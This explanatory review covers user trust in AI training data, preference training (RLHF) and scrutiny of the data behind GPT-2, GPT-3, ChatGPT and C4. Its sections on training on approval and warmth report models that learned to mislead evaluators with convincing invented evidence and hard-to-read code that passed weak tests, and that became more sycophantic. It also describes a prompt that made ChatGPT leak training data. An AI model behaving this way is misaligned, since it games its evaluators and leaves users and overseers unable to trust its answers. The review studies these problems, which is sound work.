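Participants may have missed the bias because they didn't notice that the happy faces were white, or because they noticed but didn't realise that this could affect the system. In *PSU study*, Rogers quotes Sundar's explanation that people didn't think about race because they thought the system was simply doing its job of recognising emotions. Sundar blames the machine heuristic, the belief that machines are objective. Asking participants to describe the two sets of photographs before any mention of fairness would show whether they had noticed the pattern.

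Trust in machines doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. In *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?*, Chen and Sundar (2023) describe an earlier study of theirs in which people considered racially balanced and unbalanced training data equally biased. Those participants were suspicious of both but had trouble telling them apart, which in signal detection terms is low sensitivity rather than a high criterion for calling data biased.

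People were more likely to notice bias when they saw the system read white faces correctly and misread black ones. Chen told Penn State that people who see biased results ignore the training data and judge the system by those results. This is partly sensible, because results show directly how a system treats people, while skewed data only create a risk. But users have to see results for more than one group. A white user who tried the system on their own face would find nothing wrong, though they could have noticed the risk by looking at the training images.

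### Wrong labels

People are much better at noticing mislabelled data. In their 2023 experiment, Chen and Sundar introduced 430 people to a fictional system called Emotion Reader, supposedly trained on nearly 10,000 faces that volunteers had labelled. Some participants saw a sample in which every label was correct, and others saw one in which half the labels were wrong. The first group rated the labelling 6.10 out of 7 for accuracy, while the second rated it 1.77. The first group also rated the training data about three points more credible.

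Some participants then saw the system classify two white and two black faces. It got either all four right or only the two white faces right. Other participants saw no results. The table shows the researchers' estimates of how much people trusted the system's competence, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| How credible people found the data | No results shown | All four faces right | Both black faces wrong |
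|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.37 | 4.61 | 3.53 |
| Medium | 4.87 | 5.37 | 3.62 |
| High | 5.62 | 5.75 | 3.66 |

The credibility of the training data made the most difference when people had no other information. The gap between low and high credibility was 2.25 points with no results, 1.14 points with four correct results and close to zero after the biased results.

However, people's willingness to follow the system's judgements did not show this pattern. Even after the system misread both black faces, accurate labels made the data seem more credible, which raised that willingness by an estimated 1.4 to 1.8 points. Participants may have dismissed two mistakes as bad luck. A system that read 75% of faces correctly, whatever their race, would get both white faces right and both black faces wrong about 3.5% of the time. On average, people who saw the biased results barely agreed that the system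 was racially biased (4.07 on a scale where 4 is neutral).

Accurate labels can also give false reassurance. In a training set of smiling white people and frowning black people, every label could be correct, and a user who saw a sample might trust the system more because the labels are right. Penn State's *Transparent labeling of training data may boost trust in artificial intelligence* quotes Sundar as wanting displays that make users think rather than persuade them to trust blindly. A display of correct labels alone could easily encourage blind trust.

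In another experiment, with 597 people, signs of racial diversity in the training images or among the people who labelled them made the system seem more representative. People who saw it as more representative also expected it to be fairer and trusted it more. So people do care about the make-up of training data when something draws their attention to it.

### Notices about a chatbot's data

A chatbot's training data are too large to show to users, so a developer would more likely describe them in a notice. The German team that compared a professor with a chatbot had already tested such a notice in October 2023. They asked 508 adults to imagine a friend who wanted advice about sunscreen containing nanoparticles. All participants then read a conversation with a fictional chatbot, ChatAI, but some first saw a notice that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and that its information might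 be of poor quality.

The table uses Cohen's *f*, a measure of effect size, to compare the effect of the notice with the influence of people's attitudes and experience. The researchers had decided in advance that any effect below 0.15 was too small to matter.

| | Trustworthiness of the chatbot | Credibility of its information | Objectivity of the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice about data sources | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
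| Attitude to chatbots | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| How often people used chatbots | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Attitude to nanoparticles in sunscreen | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Knowledge of chatbots | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.11 |

The notice had no significant effect on ratings of trustworthiness or credibility. It slightly lowered ratings of objectivity, but the drop was smaller than the minimum effect size the researchers had set. After controlling for the other factors, people's attitudes to chatbots accounted for about 23% of the variation in trustworthiness ratings, and the notice accounted for about 0.5%.

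This comparison probably exaggerates the role of attitudes. Participants reported their attitudes after rating ChatAI, so someone who had just found it helpful may have said they liked chatbots in general. The researchers also couldn't assign attitudes at random, although they did assign the notice that way.

Many participants did not take in the notice. When asked whether they had received information about ChatAI's data sources, 55% answered incorrectly. Excluding them barely changed the results but left only about 230 people, too few to reliably detect an effect of 0.15. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people overlook such notices than that the notices have no effect on people who read them.

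ChatAI's answers were also correct. More scepticism would have made people's judgements less accurate, so those who ignored the notice lost nothing by it.

*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) used misleading text instead. In two experiments with 1,223 Americans, most participants read an article by ChatGPT in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and high earners eventually benefit everyone. The second version of the article included invented evidence, such as a professor's finding that tax incentives had increased innovation by 30%. Some participants first read a passage explaining that AI systems pick up human biases from their training data and sometimes make things up.

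In both experiments, the passage reduced people's trust in AI-generated information in general, but it did not significantly reduce their agreement with the article's position. In the first experiment, the data were 5.7 times as probable if the passage had no effect on agreement as if it had one. The second experiment used a longer passage with more examples, and its result was less clear (*p* = 0.071), so the longer passage could have reduced agreement slightly.

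A correction after the article worked better. It stated that the evidence was largely incorrect and gave the main criticisms of the theory. People who read the correction agreed less with the article's position, and those who read both the passage and the correction did not differ significantly from people who had never seen the misleading article. Spearing and colleagues suggest that the passage made people suspicious, but that they didn't know enough economics to find the flaws themselves.

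The passage described fabrication as well as biased data, and the longer version also warned that people could use AI to mislead others. The experiments therefore can't show how much of the fall in trust came from learning about training data. They also measured agreement with political claims, such as whether tax cuts for the rich benefit society, and readers may have views on these regardless of the article's quality.

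Even direct experience of bias doesn't always reduce trust. In *Effects of Generative AI Bias on Adoption Through Trust*, Guo, Luo and colleagues (2026) had 437 Americans read an essay about either gender bias in generative AI or the technology's general development. Participants then used a mock image generator to create pictures of two occupations, chosen from six that included surgeon, engineer and lawyer. For each occupation, the generator showed them either four men or two men and two women.

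On average, neither the essay about bias nor the all-male images significantly changed people's trust. But among people whose friends and colleagues strongly approved of AI, the images lowered the trust of those who hadn't read the essay by an estimated 0.45 points on a five-point scale, and had no significant effect on those who had. Perhaps the essay had prepared its readers for what they saw. Guo and colleagues had not predicted this pattern, so it needs confirming in another study.

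### Why some information about data changes trust

These results may differ partly because a single example can reveal some problems but not others. People reacted when a frowning face was labelled "happy" and when a system classified a smiling man as sad, and both errors are visible in one image. But a smiling white man labelled "happy" is labelled correctly, and one picture of a male surgeon is not odd. Users can see those problems only by comparing many images, just as a manager would have to compare Claire's assessment with Martin's.

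This explanation fits the results, but the studies were not designed to test it. Guo's team measured trust rather than whether participants noticed the missing women, and some may have noticed but not minded. The studies also differed in how clearly the bias made the system fail at its task. A system that misreads black faces is plainly failing, while an image generator that draws only male surgeons can still meet a request for pictures of surgeons.

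The notices also gave people little to act on. Knowing that a chatbot's sources are unknown doesn't help anyone decide which of its sentences to doubt. By contrast, the clickable sources in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* were attached to particular answers, and people relied less on wrong answers that came with sources. Spearing's correction was also specific, because it concerned the article people had just read.

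In the labelling experiment, the credibility of the data mattered about twice as much to people who had seen no results as to those who had seen four correct ones. Chatbot users always have an answer to judge by, and if they take good prose as a sign of competence, they may see little reason to consider the data behind it. Fluency could hide problems in training data this way, but that is a guess, because none of these researchers varied fluency.

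### Testing fluency and data information together

An experimenter would need a language model with a known problem in its training data. Developers of leading models describe their data too broadly for this, so the experimenter could further train an openly available model on medical leaflets, with every leaflet about blood-pressure drugs ten years out of date. The model should then make more mistakes about those drugs than about others.

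An experimenter could write clumsy and polished versions of a model's right and wrong answers, and tell some readers that the model was trained on old leaflets about blood-pressure drugs. Readers who used this information well would trust its answers about those drugs less, but not its other answers. If polish leads people to disregard problems in the data, the notice would reduce belief in wrong answers less when they were polished than when they were clumsy.

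Training text would be harder to show users than images, because people can take in a grid of faces at a glance but have to read text. Chen and Sundar warn that displaying labelled examples may not work for data that aren't visual, or for labels that people dispute, such as "hate speech". A small sample can also miss problems in the data. A short description of the whole dataset may be more useful. Chen and Sundar cite 2021 work by Anik and Bunt in which information about the people represented in training data helped users identify bias.

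The experiment would also have to be large. The German team's 508 participants were enough to reliably detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between people who saw the notice and people who didn't. Reliably detecting that polished writing weakens the notice's effect by 0.3 standard deviations would take about four times as many people, or roughly 2,000, if each judged one answer, and fewer if each judged many. The notice would also need to be hard to miss, or the result would mostly reflect readers who never took it in.

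## How users' preference for polish feeds back into training

Language models are trained partly on people's judgements of earlier answers. If those people overrate polished answers or miss errors in them, preference training can build these misjudgements into the next version of the model.

### From votes to a score

Preference training works as a loop:

1. Raters see two answers to the same question and choose the better one.
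2. Developers train a second program, called a reward model, to predict those choices by giving each answer a score.
3. The language model writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable.
4. Raters compare the updated model's answers, and their choices can train the next reward model.

Developers use a reward model in the third step because paying people to judge every answer would cost too much. It usually relies on this formula:

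P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the two answers' scores. If the scores are equal, each answer should win half the time. A lead of one point raises the chance of winning to 73%, and a lead of two points to 88%. Training sets the scores so that these predictions fit the raters' choices as closely as possible. An error therefore lowers an answer's score only if it makes raters less likely to choose that answer.

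Suppose polish is worth one point to raters, and 29% of them notice a certain kind of error. When two answers are equally polished but only one contains the error, those raters choose the right answer and the rest choose at random. The right answer wins 64.5% of the votes, which corresponds to a lead of 0.6 points. The reward model then gives these scores:

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Polished | 1.0 | 0.4 |
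| Plain | 0 | −0.6 |

The polished wrong answer scores 0.4 points higher than the plain right one, so it should win about 60% of the time. For the two to tie, 46% of raters would have to notice the error. This assumes the error is equally easy to notice in either style. If polish made it harder to notice, the wrong answer's lead would be larger.

Polished right answers still score highest, so this training doesn't favour errors in themselves. But when a model can't reliably produce the right answer, such as an obscure person's birthday, polish can still raise its score. If raters like a plain "I don't know" no more than a plain right answer, a polished guess will score higher than "I don't know".

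### What raters notice

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested raters' judgement in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* by giving five language models hidden instructions to sound either cautious or assertive. Crowdworkers marked the errors in the answers, and the researchers checked a smaller sample. The table shows how many answers each group marked as containing a factual error, excluding refusals.

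| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the answers where the researchers found the most. They were told to look facts up but earned only 60 pence for each pair of answers they checked. The researchers knew what they were testing, which could have influenced their marks. They also noticed that cautious answers tended to be shorter and so contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

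In an earlier part of the study, other crowdworkers had rated answers for overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered these ratings the most, while factual errors had much less influence. A model trained on such ratings would learn that a wrong answer is often rated higher than a refusal. Assertiveness and quality ratings correlated at 0.68, although good answers may have sounded more assertive because they were good.

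Ratings of usefulness can also be a poor guide to whether an answer's sources support it. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023), 34 raters assessed four AI search engines' answers to 1,450 queries. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 for fluency and usefulness, then checked its citations.

| | Fluency | Usefulness | Sentences fully supported by citations | Citations that supported their sentence |
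|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 4.40 | 4.34 | 58.7% | 89.5% |
| NeevaAI | 4.43 | 4.48 | 67.6% | 72.0% |
| Perplexity | 4.51 | 4.56 | 68.7% | 72.7% |
| YouChat | 4.59 | 4.62 | 11.1% | 63.6% |

YouChat scored highest for fluency and usefulness but had the worst citations. Across the four systems, usefulness and citation accuracy correlated at −0.96, but four averages are very little data. Liu and colleagues suspect that copying explains the pattern. Bing Chat often copied closely from its sources, so its citations were accurate, but the copied text didn't always answer the question. An unsupported sentence may still be true, so the table doesn't show how often the systems were wrong.

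Both studies tested systems from 2023, so their error rates don't describe current models, but voters still prefer longer answers. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) found that answers 2,000 tokens longer than their rivals won 67% of comparisons, while answers 2,000 tokens shorter won only 20%. Users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, perhaps because they saw the wait as a sign of careful thought.

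### Training on approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two small models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), then measured whether people became worse at judging the answers. They used Llama-2-7B for questions about a long passage and Deepseek-Coder-7B for programming problems.

For the reading questions, the model chose between two options and argued for its choice. The researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. A pilot study had shown that people usually check programs with a few simple tests.

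Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to judge each answer to a reading question. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. None of them knew whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

| | Reading, reward from judgements of arguments | Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena votes | Programming |
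|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in answers approved (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the models were right, but people approved more of their answers. In the first column, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

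The figures indicate that people became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones (their sensitivity fell, in signal detection terms), not just more willing to approve everything. In programming, approvals of programs and errors in judging them both rose by about 14 points. If the share of correct programs stayed the same, nearly all the extra approvals went to wrong ones. By the same calculation, most of the extra approvals on the reading questions went to wrong answers with the Chatbot Arena reward, while approvals of right answers fell with the other reward.

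This is stronger evidence of harm to error detection than the experiments on polished wording, but training changed more than polish. Before training, the reading model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, far more than most people can read in three minutes, so evaluators relied heavily on these arguments.

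The programs misled people by becoming harder to read after training, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Evaluators relied on their own tests instead of following the code, and wrong programs often passed those tests. One such program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's attempt at the same problem. Training on approval seems to favour whatever gets past the evaluator, which may be smooth prose in an essay but obscure code in a program.

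### Training a model to be warm

Training a model to sound pleasant can also make it less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot responses in a warmer style without changing their meaning. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten responses.

The models trained to be warm had an error rate 7.4 percentage points higher on average than the original models' on questions about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and was 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief, such as that the capital of France is London. Warmth also makes users somewhat more likely to agree with a chatbot, so such training could produce more errors and make people more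 likely to accept them.

To test whether any further training would have damaged the models, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of them on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style that was direct, concise and unemotional. The cold models' error rates ranged from 13 points lower than the originals' to 3 points higher. The warm models gave shorter answers than the originals, but after adjusting for length, the average gap in error rates was still 7.0 points. Most of the warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests could have missed the problem.

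No raters took part in this training, so the experiment doesn't show that votes made the models less accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the link between warmth and error may come from human writing, in which people often soften the truth to be kind, or from earlier preference training in which raters rewarded warmth over correctness. In either case, a developer who tries to change only a model's tone may also change the content of its answers.

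### Separating style from content in public rankings

Chatbot Arena and similar sites rank models with the same formula that reward models use, but they give a score to each model rather than each answer. This is a simplification, and *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) reports that it fails for models that resemble each other.

A model can climb such a ranking by writing long, heavily formatted answers. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains how the group that ran Chatbot Arena tried to remove this advantage by adding a term for style:

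P(A wins) = 1/(1 + exp(−(β_A − β_B + γz)))

β_A and β_B are the models' scores. For length, z is the difference between the two answers divided by their combined length, and then standardised. Twenty extra tokens therefore count for little when the answers have 500 and 520 tokens, but for a lot when they have 20 and 40. The regression estimates γ from the votes at the same time as the models' scores. Similar terms cover headings, lists and bold text.

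Length mattered most, with a γ of 0.249, while no formatting feature exceeded 0.031. Between two equally strong models, an answer one standard deviation longer on this scale should win about 56% of the time.

Tone had a smaller effect. Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emojis and tone to the regression in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025). Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time before any adjustment, but emojis made almost no difference. After the adjustment, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell, while the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose.

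Other rankings have shown similar shifts. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site. The table shows some of the larger changes and one model that kept its place.

| Ranking | Model | Original rank | Rank after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, 2024 | ChatGPT-4o | 1 | 1 |
| Chatbot Arena, 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
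| Chatbot Arena, 2024 | GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 11 |
| Chatbot Arena, 2024 | Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 |
| Scale AI, 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 4 |
| Scale AI, 2025 | GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 |
| Compar:IA, 2026 (formatting only) | Mistral Large | 3 | 24 |
| Compar:IA, 2026 (formatting only) | GPT-5.3 | 45 | 27 |

When Zilinskas and colleagues also adjusted for length and language, 36 of the 116 models moved at least ten places. Bold text and a varied vocabulary were most consistently linked with winning. Two of the three readability measures had no significant link with winning, and the third had only a small one. These results count against the idea that voters simply reward whatever is easiest to read, although modern chatbots may all write clearly enough that the remaining differences don't matter.

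An adjusted ranking isn't necessarily a better measure of ability. A longer answer may win because it is more complete, in which case adjusting for length would hide some real difference in quality. Zilinskas and colleagues compared both versions of their ranking with outside tests and found no clear sign that the adjusted one measured capability better. They recommend publishing the two side by side. LMSYS warned that its analysis was observational, and hoped to run randomised trials in which only the style would vary.

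Developers have a commercial reason to train models to win users' votes. Chatbot Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental Maverick was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argues that private testing and unequal access to the site's data let some companies fit their models to its voters. The site, now called Arena, has shown the style-adjusted ranking by default since May 2025. This reduces the reward for length and formatting, but not for confident false statements that win votes.

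### A recent run of the loop

In autumn 2026, Huang, Wang and colleagues ran this feedback loop with AI agents in place of human developers (*RSI Arena*, 2026). Ten agents each spent up to six days turning the same base model into an assistant. Visitors to a website and a research conference then compared the assistants without knowing which was which. In comparisons with a clear winner, the longer answer won 72% of the time. Each agent received the votes on its own assistant and had three more days to improve it.

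After adjustment for length and formatting, eight of the ten assistants improved relative to a reference model trained by NVIDIA. The median gain was 28 points, enough to raise an assistant's win rate from 50% to about 54%. Scores on capability tests barely changed. The typical assistant closed only another 2% of the original gap between the base model and NVIDIA's, and the assistants that gained most with voters weren't the ones that gained most on the tests.

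The assistant whose median answer grew from 61 to 508 tokens gained the most with voters. The adjustment should have removed most of the direct advantage of length, but the 61-token answers may also have left out things people wanted to know. The experiment doesn't show that voters were misled, since nobody measured whether they had approved wrong answers. Votes also reflected ability to some extent, as the assistants' ratings and test scores correlated at 0.73 after the first round.

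### What can weaken the loop

Preference training can make models more accurate when raters notice errors, and post-training reduces some common misconceptions. In the invented example, raising the share of raters who notice the error from 29% to 60% would increase the penalty from 0.6 points to 1.4. The plain, correct answer would then beat the polished, wrong one about 60% of the time.

Hosking and colleagues suggest using trained raters with better incentives. They also found that some models got equally good ratings while sounding less assertive, so developers may be able to make models less assertive without sacrificing quality. But raters probably need time as well as expertise. The evaluators in the experiment by Wen and colleagues were experienced readers and programmers who earned more for correct judgements, and they still became less accurate.

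Tools that criticise an answer or write tests for it could help raters use their time better. Wen and colleagues note that researchers had rarely tried such tools on errors that mislead people. Replacing human raters with AI ones is a doubtful remedy, because *Style Outweighs Substance* found that AI judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of a model's behaviour. Better fact-checking would do little to reduce covert bias, which a rater can't see in a single pair of answers.

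Developers don't need raters when a computer can check the answer. When Wen and colleagues rewarded their models for being right instead of for winning approval, the models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. The check has to be thorough, though. The reward that produced the misleading programs was also automatic, but it covered only the two easiest tests. A computer also can't check whether a chatbot was right to advise someone to leave their job, so developers still depend largely on raters' opinions of such answers.

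## How first reactions to fluent models compare with later scrutiny of their data

Few users see a model's training data, but researchers and journalists sometimes examine it. If fluency distracts people from problems in the data, questions about a fluent new model's data should arise much later than enthusiasm for the model. OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019), GPT-3 (2020) and ChatGPT (2022) are useful cases to compare because each wrote more fluently than the last and attracted public attention.

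If people were slow to question the models' data, fluency may not have been the cause. OpenAI may have kept the data secret, or the datasets may have been too expensive to examine. The people who praised the models may also have been different from those who examined the data.

### GPT-2 and the fear of fake news

*Better language models and their implications*, OpenAI's February 2019 announcement of GPT-2, described the model's writing as close to human quality and coherent over a page or more. It also listed faults, including repetition, sudden changes of topic and fires that burned under water. On familiar subjects such as Brexit, the model wrote a reasonable passage about half the time. OpenAI had picked the published samples by hand, though it considered them fairly typical.

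OpenAI at first released only a much smaller version of its model because it feared people would use the full one to write misleading news, spam and abusive posts. The press repeated this fear in headlines such as the World Economic Forum's *Scientists have made an AI that they think is too dangerous to release* (2019). The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* describes a flurry of similar coverage and an argument on Twitter and Reddit about whether OpenAI should have withheld the model.

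A day after OpenAI announced GPT-2, Howard (2019) wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that the general reaction was amazement and concern, but that academics who worked on language processing were largely negative. They said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it mainly to get media attention.

Most of these early comments were about how people might use the model's prose, not about the text it had learned from. But OpenAI gave biased language as one reason for caution, and *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) mentions the company's research into the model's biases.

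OpenAI also said that its training data came from about eight million web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The company kept only links with at least three "karma", a score based on other users' votes, which it treated as a rough sign of quality. It withheld the dataset in February and published part of it in May.

Nineteen months after GPT-2's announcement, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues reported on the contents of its training data in *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020). They had the text but not the addresses of the pages it came from, so they matched it against a public recreation of the dataset that included them, which let them trace about 2.3 million documents. They then checked the news sites against reliability ratings and searched Reddit's records to see which forums the links came from.

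At least 272,000 of the traced documents, about 12%, came from news sites with low or mixed reliability. Reddit users had shared at least 63,000 on forums that Reddit has banned or restricted, including at least 40,000 on The_Donald and 4,000 on WhiteRights. If the untraced documents were like the traced ones, the full dataset would contain nearly a million from unreliable news sites.

A page shared on a banned forum isn't necessarily bad, since racists also link to ordinary newspaper articles. For a more direct measure, Gehman and colleagues used software that rates how toxic a text is. It classed 4.3% of GPT-2's training documents as toxic, about twice the share in the public imitation, even though OpenAI had excluded links from some offensive forums. The software can mistake harmless text for abuse because of a single word, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But karma was clearly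 a weak check on quality, presumably because people also vote for links that amuse them or they agree with.

### GPT-3 and data that outsiders couldn't inspect

GPT-3, announced in May 2020, was more than 100 times the size of GPT-2. It caused new excitement that summer, when OpenAI gave selected users access, but critics responded quickly. In July, MIT Technology Review called it "shockingly good—and completely mindless". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tweeted that the hype was "way too much" and that GPT-3 still made silly mistakes.

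GPT-3's developers had already tested it for bias involving gender, race and religion when they introduced it in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020). They concluded that "internet-trained models have internet-scale biases", and expected further studies to find more. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) records a workshop where specialists accepted that these biases existed and discussed what to do about them. One pointed out that every dataset is biased in some way, so developers have to decide which biases are harmful.

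OpenAI also said roughly where GPT-3's training text came from. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, summarise the mixture:

| Source | Share of GPT-3's training data |
|---|---|
| Filtered pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web | 60% |
| Pages linked from Reddit | 22% |
| Two collections called Books1 and Books2 | 8% each |
| English Wikipedia | 3% |

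OpenAI did not release this text or say which books it had used. Its staff tried to remove standard test questions from the data, but a software bug left some in. They discovered the problem after training, when starting again would have cost too much, and could only estimate how much the remaining questions had inflated GPT-3's scores.

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, March 2021), the best-known criticism of such datasets, connected that criticism directly with fluency. Bender and colleagues argue that readers understand a text by imagining a writer who means something by it. Readers do the same with a language model's output, although in their view the model only strings together word sequences according to how they combined in its training text. Readers therefore supply part of the coherence they see. Because they take the output as meaningful, prejudices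 that the model learned from the web can influence them too.

Researchers still disagree about whether a model can learn meaning from text alone. Whatever the answer, people would imagine a writer behind the text, as ELIZA's users seem to have done. But Bender and colleagues argued this without running an experiment, so they didn't measure how much fluency affects readers' attention to bias.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" introduced the term "documentation debt" for the risk that a dataset will be both undocumented and too large to document later. The paper recommends budgeting for documentation from the start and collecting no more text than that budget covers.

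"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" bases its argument partly on who uses the internet, because GPT-3's data couldn't be inspected. GPT-2's data came from pages linked on Reddit, and a 2016 survey found that 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. These figures make a skew towards men and young adults likely but don't measure it, since the person who posts a link usually didn't write the page.

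The paper met resistance from Google, where Timnit Gebru helped lead the AI ethics team. According to Science for the People's *Stochastic Parrots*, Google fired her after she refused to take her name off the paper. Google said it had accepted her resignation. On either account, the resistance came from an employer with a commercial interest in language models rather than from readers impressed by the models' fluency.

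### Whose text a filter removed

The nearest public equivalent to GPT-3's web data was the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, which Google researchers built in 2019 to train their T5 model. It contains 365 million documents and about 156 billion tokens from one month's snapshot of Common Crawl. Google had published the scripts for making C4, but running them cost thousands of dollars. In April 2021, Dodge and colleagues released a copy for public download and reported what they found in it.

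The largest source of text in C4 was Google's patent site, which includes patents that software had translated into English, so a model trained on C4 learned partly from machine-generated text. Just over half of a sample of pages came from servers in the United States. India had only 3.4% as many pages as the United States, despite its tens of millions of English speakers.

Dodge and colleagues also examined what Google had left out. The filter discarded every page that contained any word from a list of about 400, most of them related to sex. Someone had compiled the list to stop a search engine from suggesting rude words. The researchers used software to estimate the dialect of each document, then compared how often the filter had removed documents in each dialect.

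| Most likely dialect | Documents removed |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

After filtering, only 0.07% of the documents were in African American English. Judging by the removal rates and the size of the corpus before and after filtering, the share would have been only about 0.11% without the word list, so the list was not the main reason the share was so low. The software used to identify dialects was trained on tweets, so it may have misjudged longer web pages.

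The list removed a lot of harmless text. Only 31% of the discarded documents the researchers sampled fell into mainly sexual categories, while others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. Among the discarded documents they read, 36% of those that mentioned "gay" and 22% of those that mentioned "lesbian" were not offensive or not sexual.

Dodge and colleagues also found a possible source of bias in the text that remained in C4. A question-answering model based on T5 tended to link Jewish people with good qualities and Arab people with bad ones when asked, for example, which of two women was a bad driver. In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words near "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% near "Arab". They acknowledge that this doesn't prove the text caused the model's bias.

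Users could have noticed the model's preference by asking enough questions, but they couldn't have told from its answers that a web page had been discarded, however well or badly it wrote.

### ChatGPT's first week

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and a million people had signed up within five days. In *I think this is the most disruptive technology*, Haque, Dharmadasa and colleagues (2022) collected English-language tweets that mentioned ChatGPT between 5 and 7 December. Removing retweets and duplicates left 10,732. Software sorted these into nine topics, and the researchers took 100 at random from each. Two researchers labelled each sampled tweet as positive, negative or neutral.

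| Topic | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment and creativity | 92% | Not stated |
| Language processing | 83% | 14% |
| Software development | 81% | 6% |
| Chatbot intelligence | 78% | 20% |
| Business | 75% | 5% |
| Future careers | 75% | 16% |
| Search engines | 54% | 15% |
| Education | 52% | 32% |
| Testing its answers | 38% | 22% |

*Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media to Unravel Jobs and Diversity Challenges* (2023) reports that Haque and colleagues found 83% of tweets positive, but that matches their figure for a single topic, language processing. The average across the nine topics is 70%.

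People were happiest with ChatGPT when they used it for jokes and poems, where a false statement does little harm, and least happy when they tested its answers. The gap between these two topics is 54 percentage points. With 100 tweets per topic, each percentage could be off by up to about ten points, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap.

Some users noticed errors within a week of ChatGPT's release. One complained of wrong answers to chemistry questions, and another found it scary "just how confidently incorrect it was". Several mentioned that Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, had temporarily banned ChatGPT's answers because too many were wrong. A few also considered the data, and one warned people not to trust ChatGPT blindly because nobody had fully verified the internet text it was trained on.

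These tweets measure enthusiasm better than trust. Someone who posts a funny poem by ChatGPT may not trust its answers about medicine. The people who tweeted about the new chatbot in its first week were also an unusual group, since many were software developers, academics or students.

*Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media* found that news headlines were also mostly positive. It describes Leiter and colleagues' study of 300,000 tweets in several languages. Tweets in English were positive overall, but those in other languages were more negative, so Haque's English sample may have missed some of the early criticism.

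OpenAI disclosed less about ChatGPT's data than about GPT-3's. The launch announcement said that human trainers had written example conversations and ranked answers, but it did not break down the text used to train the underlying model. In March 2023, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 cited competition and safety as reasons for not describing how the dataset had been built.

Outsiders had to infer what was in ChatGPT's training data from its output. In November 2023, a team that included Milad Nasr and Nicholas Carlini reported that when they told ChatGPT to repeat a word forever, it sometimes stopped and reproduced passages from its training data. They extracted more than 10,000 passages for about $200. Researchers can use such passages to prove that a particular text was in the data, but not to determine what share of the data was unreliable or whose writing was missing.

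### Newspapers and courts

Journalists began investigating training data soon after ChatGPT's launch. In April 2023, The Washington Post and the Allen Institute for AI ranked the websites in C4, a dataset Google and Meta had used to train models, and let readers search for their own sites. The dataset included a market for pirated e-books, the Russian state broadcaster RT and VDARE, an anti-immigration site. OpenAI had not said what data it had used to train ChatGPT.

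That August, Alex Reisner of The Atlantic identified more than 170,000 books in Books3, a collection of pirated books that Meta and others had used. The magazine published a searchable list of them in September.

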